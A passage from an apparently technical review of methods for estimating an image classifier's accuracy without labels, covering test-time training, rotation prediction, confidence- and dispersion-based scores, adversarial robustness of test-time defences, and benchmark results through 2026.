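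Updating the encoder on the auxiliary task can lower classification accuracy under a large shift, because the shift moves the features into a region that neither head was trained on. The update can lower the auxiliary loss by moving points to the correct side of the auxiliary head's boundary, but it doesn't control which side of the classification boundary they end up on. Liu and colleagues give no auxiliary accuracies for the failed case. But the update is meant to improve auxiliary performance, so a line fitted to the two accuracies beforehand would probably predict a rise in classification accuracy when it actually fell.

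Their remedy, TTT++, stores the average and covariance of the features on the training data. During the update, the computer minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{auxiliary}} + \lambda_z \mathcal{L}_{z} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{s}.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{z}$ measures how far the averages and covariances of the encoder's outputs on the test data are from the stored ones, and $\mathcal{L}_{s}$ does the same for the auxiliary head's outputs. The weights $\lambda_z$ and $\lambda_s$ set how much each term counts. In the case where ordinary test-time training failed, TTT++ raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

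### What a perfect auxiliary score guarantees

Liu and colleagues also prove two theorems about classification accuracy after an update. Both rest on three assumptions:

- The test data have the same mix of classes and auxiliary answers as the training data, including how often each pair occurs together.
- The network solves both tasks perfectly on the training data.
- After the update, the features have the same distribution as in training, both overall and among examples with the same auxiliary answer.

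Together, the last two assumptions imply that auxiliary accuracy is 100% after the update, because the auxiliary head receives the same features for each answer as it did in training, when it was always right.

Let $P(s)$ be the share of examples with auxiliary answer $s$, and $P(k \mid s)$ the share of those that belong to class $k$. The first theorem gives a lower limit:

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \sum_s P(s)\, \max\left\{0,\; 2\max_k P(k \mid s) - 1\right\}.$$

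If 90% of the examples with each auxiliary answer belong to one class, classification accuracy is at least 80%.

The second theorem adds the assumption that the features contain no information about the class beyond what the auxiliary answer gives. This could happen after a very long update. The accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_s P(s) \sum_k P(k \mid s)^2.$$

The square appears because, among examples with answer $s$, the classifier still predicts class $k$ with probability $P(k \mid s)$, but its prediction no longer depends on the true class. The prediction and the true class are therefore both $k$ with probability $P(k \mid s)^2$. With two classes and a 90% match, the accuracy is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$.

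Rotation is the worst case for both formulas, because the angle carries no information about the class. With ten equally common classes, $P(k \mid s)$ is always 0.1, and the second formula gives

$$10 \times 0.1^2 = 10\%,$$

which is no better than guessing. The first theorem gives a lower limit of 0. With a rotation accuracy of 100%, the warden's line, $\hat{c} = 1.2a - 25$, would estimate a classification accuracy of 95%.

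This calculation describes an encoder that has lost everything except rotation, and real updates stop long before that. The table gives the classification errors that Liu and colleagues measured, in percent:

| Update at test time | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 61.2 | 12.1 |
| Normalisation statistics only | 15.7 | 43.3 | 14.1 |
| Rotation | 14.3 | 40.4 | 11.0 |
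| Contrastive matching | 10.7 | 36.9 | 9.7 |
| TTT++ with contrastive matching | 9.8 | 34.1 | 9.5 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10, updating on the rotation task halved the error, so the encoder kept a lot of information about the classes. However, much of that gain may not come from the rotation task, because recalculating the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its features reduced the error almost as much without any auxiliary task.

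Contrastive matching did better than rotation on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues chose it because contrastive features work well for classification and because their theorems imply that an auxiliary task works better when it is closely related to the main one. But the theorems assume that training and test data share a fixed set of auxiliary answers. In contrastive matching, the right answer is another copy of the same picture, so the theorems don't apply directly and the evidence for its advantage over rotation is experimental.

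An update can also reduce the average error while increasing the error for one class. On VisDA-C, where networks train on computer-generated images and are tested on real ones, contrastive updates reduced the average error per class from 58.7% to 25.7% but increased the error for cars from 30.6% to 37.0%.

### Why an update needs a new line

The fitted line describes a network with fixed weights, so it no longer applies once test-time training has minimised the auxiliary loss on the test data. That training changes the weights to improve the same score that the line uses to estimate classification accuracy. Suppose rotation accuracy in the new valley is 85% and an update raises it to 95%. The estimate rises from 77% to 89%, but the true classification accuracy may have risen by two points or fallen by ten. If the update ran long enough, rotation accuracy would be close to 100% at every site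 and could no longer be used to tell where the classifier is more or less accurate.

The warden can still measure auxiliary accuracy before any update, but the estimate applies only to the network without the update. Estimating the updated network's accuracy would require a new line, which one could fit by updating a separate copy of the network on part of each synthetic test set and measuring both accuracies on the rest. With 200 synthetic sets, that means 200 updates. Liu and colleagues did not try this because their aim was to improve classification.

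The new line would also apply to only one way of running the updates. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested how sensitive two popular methods are to the learning rate and number of steps. Both methods update the network using the classifier's own predictions, without an auxiliary task. Poor settings reduced accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 59.2% for one method and 64.4% for the other. For the second method, taking more steps per batch first raised accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, then lowered it to 68.4%.

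Some systems keep every update, so the network changes with each batch, and a line fitted earlier to relate the two accuracies may no longer be right. Zhao and colleagues also found that no existing adaptation method handled every common type of shift, even with the best settings. Changes in the mix of classes were among the hard cases.

### Attacks aimed at the classifier

An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image to fool the classifier. If those changes also lowered accuracy on the auxiliary task, that drop might reveal the classifier's loss of accuracy.

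Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, measured how attacks on a classifier affect contrastive matching. They added a small contrastive network to trained classifiers and trained it on the classifiers' features for clean images. Attacks on the classifier also raised the contrastive loss, although they had not targeted it.

They used this to repair pictures before classifying them, by searching for a second small change that lowers the contrastive loss. They reported that the repair raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under a standard collection of attacks from 60.22% to 67.79%. That classifier had already been trained to resist attacks.

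The rise in contrastive loss is direct evidence that an attack on one task can disturb the other. But Mao and colleagues did not use the loss to estimate classification accuracy. They also trained the contrastive part after the classifier, so a jointly trained network might behave differently. Estimating accuracy also requires the auxiliary score to fall by the right amount.

The toy network used to explain why the two accuracies fall together also shows how far off the estimated accuracy could be. On clean pictures, its classification accuracy is 93.3% and its rotation accuracy is 97.7%. Suppose an attack lowers every classification score by 3 standard deviations, which reduces classification accuracy to 6.7%, and the heads overlap slightly, so the attack also moves each rotation score by 0.6 standard deviations. Because the angle is independent of the class, the shift hurts the rotation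 head on half the pictures and helps it on the other half. Rotation accuracy therefore falls only to 95.7%, and the line fitted to noisy pictures gives an estimated classification accuracy of 90%.

Nobody seems to have published the corresponding measurement for a real rotation head. The closest experiment is a stress test in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). They fitted lines for several label-free estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10, then applied them to attacked images. The main comparison includes rotation, but the tables of results under attack omit it.

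The estimates they did report were badly wrong. With a fairly weak attack, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 4.0%, while the line based on its average confidence gave 100.3%, because the attack had made the classifier confident in its wrong answers. Yu and colleagues' own method, which measures how much a network changes when retrained on the classifier's predictions, gave the closest estimate, 68.2%. With the strongest attack, their method gave 71.9% when the true accuracy was 0%.

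These attacks were not designed to evade the estimates, but an attacker who knows about the auxiliary head can try to raise the classification loss while keeping the auxiliary loss low. Mao and colleagues tested such an attack and found that keeping the contrastive loss low made the attack less effective against the classifier. They concluded that an attacker would do best to ignore their defence.

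Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) later contradicted that conclusion in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, which re-tested nine defences that adapt at test time, using attacks that took each defence into account. With Mao and colleagues' method, the classifier got 58.4% right, below both the 63.83% originally reported and the 59.4% it got with no repair. Another defence, which trained its self-supervised part jointly with the classifier, fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

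Croce and colleagues showed that a defence's good results against ordinary attacks can disappear once the attack is designed to account for the self-supervised part. They tested defences, not accuracy estimates, so their results don't show that an attacker can make a fitted line give wrong estimates. A fair test of the line would therefore need two kinds of attacked test sets, one in which the attack targets only the classification head and one in which it is also designed to keep auxiliary accuracy high.

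## Comparison with confidence, agreement and other label-free estimates

Most label-free estimates need no auxiliary task. They use the classifier's own probabilities, features or weights, so most of them work on a classifier that is already in use. Six of them appear repeatedly in comparisons:

- Average confidence is the mean, over all test pictures, of the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. Networks are often overconfident on shifted data, which makes this estimate too high.
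- Thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced under the name ATC, starts with labelled pictures from the original source. It finds the threshold at which the share of pictures above it equals the classifier's accuracy. The share of new pictures above the same threshold is then the estimate.
- Agreement is the share of new pictures on which two separately trained classifiers give the same answer. It is too high when both make the same mistakes.
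- Projection Norm is the method of Yu and colleagues. The classifier labels the test pictures, a fresh network trains on those labels, and the score is the distance between its weights and those of a reference network trained on the original data. A larger distance suggests more errors.
- Feature dispersion comes from Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. It groups the pictures by predicted class, averages the features in each group, and measures how far these averages are from the overall average. Widely separated groups suggest high accuracy.
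- The nuclear norm, which Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, applied to this problem, treats the classifier's probabilities as a matrix with one row per picture and one column per class. It is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is large when the predictions are confident and spread over many classes.

A small example shows how the nuclear norm differs from confidence. For $M$ pictures and $K$ classes, the largest possible value is $\sqrt{\min(M,K)\,M}$, and dividing by it gives a score of at most 1. With four pictures and two classes, the scores are:

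| Predictions | Average confidence | Scaled nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain elk, two certain wolves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four certain elk | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Four even splits between elk and wolf | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If fog makes the classifier call every animal an elk, the nuclear norm falls even though confidence does not. But if all four animals really are elk, a perfect classifier also scores 0.71. The method therefore assumes the classes are reasonably balanced.

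### The 2022 comparison

Yu and colleagues compared rotation with five other methods in 2022. They fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet (ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG11) on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The test sets had 18 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each method, they measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between its score and the true error across these sets. The table gives averages over the three networks.

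| Method | $R^2$, CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 | $R^2$, CIFAR-100 | Rank correlation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.816 | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.954 |
| Average confidence | 0.904 | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.975 |
| Entropy | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.888 | 0.966 |
| Agreement | 0.734 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.981 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.913 | 0.989 | 0.939 | 0.980 |
| Projection Norm | 0.935 | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.992 |

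Rotation came last on three of the four measures. On the fourth, $R^2$ on CIFAR-10, only agreement scored lower. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, the CIFAR-10 figures would mean typical errors of 6.4 points for rotation, 4.4 for thresholded confidence and 3.8 for Projection Norm.

Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They left out rotation prediction because sentences can't be rotated. The other methods did much worse than on images, with an average $R^2$ of 0.603 for Projection Norm and 0.522 for thresholded confidence.

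The CIFAR-10 result for rotation is surprisingly low. In the 2021 rotation study, Pearson's $r$ on CIFAR-10 was between 0.975 and 0.990 ($R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.98). For VGG-11, the value was 0.98 in that study and 0.826 in the study by Yu and colleagues. The two studies roughly agree on CIFAR-100. Their test sets differ, and so does their training, since the 2021 networks did not start from ImageNet weights as far as their description shows. A weaker rotation head could also be responsible, because Yu and colleagues define the rotation score but do not mention the head when they describe the training.

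$R^2$ is also a lenient measure for every method here, because each method's line is fitted using labels from the same test sets. Thresholded confidence estimates accuracy directly, without a line, and a high $R^2$ does not show that this estimate is right. Yu and colleagues found that average and thresholded confidence often underestimated the error on the hardest sets. Both methods had very high rank correlations, however, so fitting a curve would probably correct much of the underestimation. A curve would help rotation less, because rotation more often puts the test sets in the wrong order.

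### Which methods make the same mistakes

Combining two estimates helps most when they are wrong on different test sets. Yu and colleagues checked for this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 by correlating the methods' residuals around their fitted lines. Rotation's residuals had a correlation of 0.80 with those of agreement, 0.67 with those of average confidence and entropy, 0.65 with those of thresholded confidence, and 0.03 with those of Projection Norm.

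Let two estimates have residuals with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$. The residual variance of their plain average is

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\rho s_1 s_2}{4}.$$

If both estimates are typically off by 5 points, averaging reduces this to 4.5 points when $\rho = 0.65$ and to 3.6 when $\rho = 0.03$. But rotation was less accurate than its partners in this experiment, so a plain average gives it too much weight. Applying the formula to the published figures gives:

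| Combination | $R^2$ of the better method alone | $R^2$ of a plain average | $R^2$ with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and thresholded confidence | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.937 |
| Rotation and Projection Norm | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.982 |
| Thresholded confidence and Projection Norm | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.986 |

Yu and colleagues tested only the last combination and measured an $R^2$ of 0.982, which matches the calculation. Adding rotation to thresholded confidence would therefore gain almost nothing. Adding it to Projection Norm could help slightly, with a weight of about 18% on rotation, but adding thresholded confidence instead would help more and needs no extra head. These figures come from one network and one family of corruptions, and other shifts could give different correlations.

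A linear model in the same paper suggests why Projection Norm's mistakes are so different. Let $\theta_\star$ be the correct weights, and let $P$ keep only the directions in which the training data vary. The classifier learns $P\theta_\star$. On $m$ test inputs $\tilde{X}$, its outputs and its loss are

$$\text{outputs} = \tilde{X}P\theta_\star, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{m}\lVert \tilde{X}(I-P)\theta_\star \rVert^2.$$

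The loss depends on exactly the part of $\theta_\star$ that is missing from the outputs. If test data vary in a direction that never varied in training, the loss can grow while the outputs, and any confidence score based on them, stay the same. Projection Norm still changes, because the fresh network learns from the test inputs and ends up with different weights.

Yu and colleagues say the older methods overlap because they all rework the classifier's output scores. That explanation doesn't apply to rotation prediction, which has its own head, but a rotation head trained on the same images could still fail on the same kinds of images as the classifier. Another possibility is that all these scores follow similar curves when plotted against accuracy, so a straight-line fit makes errors in the same places.

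### Results on natural shifts

The shifted image sets in the main 2022 comparison were all corrupted copies of CIFAR pictures. The 2023 study by Xie and colleagues added pictures from different sources. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to eleven datasets and introduced a gradient score. The score uses the classifier's prediction as the label when the prediction's probability is above 0.5, and a random label otherwise. It then measures how much one training step on these labels would change the last layer, where a large change suggests low accuracy.

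The table gives the average $R^2$ over three networks in the 2024 study. (The averages here come from the figures for each network, because several of the printed averages don't match them.)

| Dataset | Rotation | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Projection Norm | Nuclear norm | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
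| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Entity-13, new subclasses | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Entity-30, new subclasses | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Living-17, new subclasses | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 | – | 0.93 |
| Office-31, new sources | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.16 | – | 0.61 |
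| Office-Home, new sources | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Office-31 and Office-Home contain everyday objects from sources such as shop catalogues and webcams. On Office-Home, rotation did better than the nuclear norm and almost as well as the gradient score, while Projection Norm failed. The 2023 study found a similar pattern on PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average $R^2$ there was 0.85 for rotation, 0.86 for dispersion and 0.29 for Projection Norm.

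Rotation prediction may be more reliable on these datasets because its answers are scored against the true angles. A classifier can be confidently wrong about a sketch, which inflates a confidence score, but a wrong answer about the angle lowers rotation accuracy however confident it is.

The evidence from natural shifts is thin, however. Office-31 has three sources, so training on each and testing on the other two gives six points from three separately trained networks. If the six points were independent, an $R^2$ of 0.57 would give a 95% confidence interval for $r$ of −0.15 to 0.97. PACS and Office-Home each have twelve points. Combining points from different networks also puts some methods at a disadvantage. Two of the three Office-31 sources have fewer than 1,000 images, which is too few for Projection Norm.

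On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, rotation prediction had an average $R^2$ of about 0.91, even though tissue has no natural upright orientation. But every rank correlation in that part of the table is 1 or 0.5, which suggests that there were only three test sets. A high $R^2$ is easy to get with so few points.

The rankings also depend on how researchers implement each method. Dispersion had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on Office-Home in the 2023 study, which normalised the features for that experiment, but 0.43 in the 2024 study.

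The rotation figures for CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet are identical in the 2023 and 2024 papers, so the later study appears to have reused them. On Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50 also have the same $R^2$ for rotation, average confidence and thresholded confidence, which looks like a copying mistake. The 2023 paper doesn't describe how the rotation head was trained, and the 2024 paper says only to learn an additional rotation classifier during pre-training. It is unclear, then, whether the head was trained the same way across the comparisons, or whether any of them followed the 2021 recipe.

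The 2023 study also repeated the corruption tests using images from only half the classes. For the two networks tested, the average $R^2$ on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.83 to 0.65 for rotation and from 0.92 to 0.85 for thresholded confidence. On CIFAR-100, rotation's $R^2$ hardly changed. These values describe lines fitted separately within each set-up. Applying a line fitted on all the classes to the half set could give larger errors.

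### Requirements and costs

The biggest practical difference is what has to happen before the classifier goes into use:

| Method | Extra training before use | Labelled pictures from the original source | Work for each new test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Joint training with a rotation head | For fitting the line | Four passes per picture |
| Average confidence | None | None, or some for calibration | One pass per picture |
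| Thresholded confidence | None | For choosing the threshold | One pass per picture |
| Agreement | A second classifier | None for the raw score | One pass through each classifier |
| Projection Norm | None | For fitting the line | Training a fresh network |
| Dispersion and nuclear norm | None | For fitting the line | One pass per picture |

Anyone whose finished classifier has no rotation head would have to replace the classifier to use rotation prediction. They can calculate average confidence right away, because it uses only the probabilities the classifier already produces.

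The 2024 study by Xie and colleagues lists rotation, dispersion and the nuclear norm as methods that need no training data. The scores can be computed without it, but converting a rotation or dispersion score into an accuracy requires a line fitted on labelled sets. Thresholded confidence also needs labelled images, but only one ordinary validation set and no synthetic copies.

Projection Norm is by far the slowest method to run. In the 2023 study, it took an average of 326 seconds per CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 11 seconds for dispersion. It also needs many test images. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, its $R^2$ was 0.942 with 1,000 images, 0.903 with 500 and 0.466 with 100. Dispersion still worked well with 50 images in the 2023 study's CIFAR-10 tests.

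Rotation should work better than Projection Norm on small test sets, because it requires no training on them. With 100 pictures and a rotation accuracy of 85%, the estimate from the warden's line would have a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points due to sampling. That is tolerable for a first look at a new valley, though labelling 100 pictures would also be quick.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

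*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores, all based on the classifier's outputs. All three people who wrote the 2021 rotation study also worked on this paper, but its benchmark contains no auxiliary task. According to the paper, many methods based on self-supervision or agreement need several models or changes to the network. The table shows the average $R^2$ for four of the scores. The optimal transport score measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to match a balanced set of classes.

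| Test sets | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| CUB-200, bird species | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet, ordinary corruptions | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, 3D corruptions | 0.956 | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.975 |

The 3D corruptions use the depth of the scene, so fog, for example, is thicker around distant objects. Thresholded confidence did best on these corruptions, and the nuclear norm had the highest average on the other three. The bird results are the most relevant to telling similar species apart. They confirm what Deng and colleagues found in 2023, when the nuclear norm had an average $R^2$ of 0.989 on CUB-200 and thresholded confidence had 0.727.

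The nuclear norm is less reliable when some classes are much rarer than others. In the 2025 benchmark, Deng and colleagues removed pictures from some ImageNet classes and found that its reliability fell once the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many pictures as the most common one. Average confidence still tracked true accuracy at a ratio of 0.1. A valley with hundreds of hares and two wolverines is far more uneven than either ratio, so average confidence, the simpler score, may suit the warden better.

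The benchmark also includes iWildCam, a wildlife camera dataset with 182 classes, but the task there was to rank 66 models on one unlabelled test set. The rank correlation with true performance was 0.912 for average confidence and 0.876 for the nuclear norm. A score that measured only how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes had a correlation of −0.415, so it tended to rank worse models higher.

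Another 2026 paper, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, handles uneven classes by fitting a separate confidence correction for each class on labelled validation data. Networks trained on uneven data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single correction cannot fix both. The method can also estimate sensitivity, the share of a class's pictures that the classifier correctly identifies, which matters because overall accuracy could be 95% even if the classifier missed every wolverine. The paper reports 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks, with the most robust results coming from combining several confidence scores.

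### Asking a foundation model

All the methods so far rely on the classifier being tested, or on networks trained from the same data or the classifier's predictions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds predictions from CLIP or SigLIP, foundation models trained on huge collections of captioned pictures. These models can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class.

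The method first rescales the foundation model's probabilities to match the classifier's as closely as possible over the whole test set, because CLIP's raw scores are almost the same for every class. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each picture, giving more weight to the more confident model. The picture's score is the sum, over classes, of the classifier's probability times the averaged one. The method counts a picture as misclassified if its score is at or below a threshold chosen on labelled validation data.

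Suppose the classifier gives each of two pictures 90% elk and 10% moose. After rescaling, CLIP gives the first picture 70% elk and 30% moose, for a score of 0.75, and the second 30% elk and 70% moose, for a score of 0.61. With a threshold of 0.65, the method would count the first picture as correct and the second as an error. Thresholding the classifier's confidence would give both pictures the same result, because that confidence is 90% for each.

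Across 18 dataset results covering several networks and stages of training, the mean absolute error was 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method, a version of optimal transport with a threshold. The CLIP version was the most accurate on six of the 18 results. Its advantage over optimal transport is small, and an average error of 6.5 points is too large to tell a classifier that is 70% accurate from one that is 75% accurate. An $R^2$ near 0.98 on corrupted pictures therefore does not guarantee a small error elsewhere.

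This comparison also has no auxiliary-task baseline, so the 2024 results are the closest to a direct test of rotation against the current leading methods. A foundation model could detect some mistakes that rotation misses, such as a wolf labelled "coyote" in a clear, upright picture. But it must be able to distinguish the two species itself, and it may not help much in telling a marten from a fisher in grainy infrared pictures.
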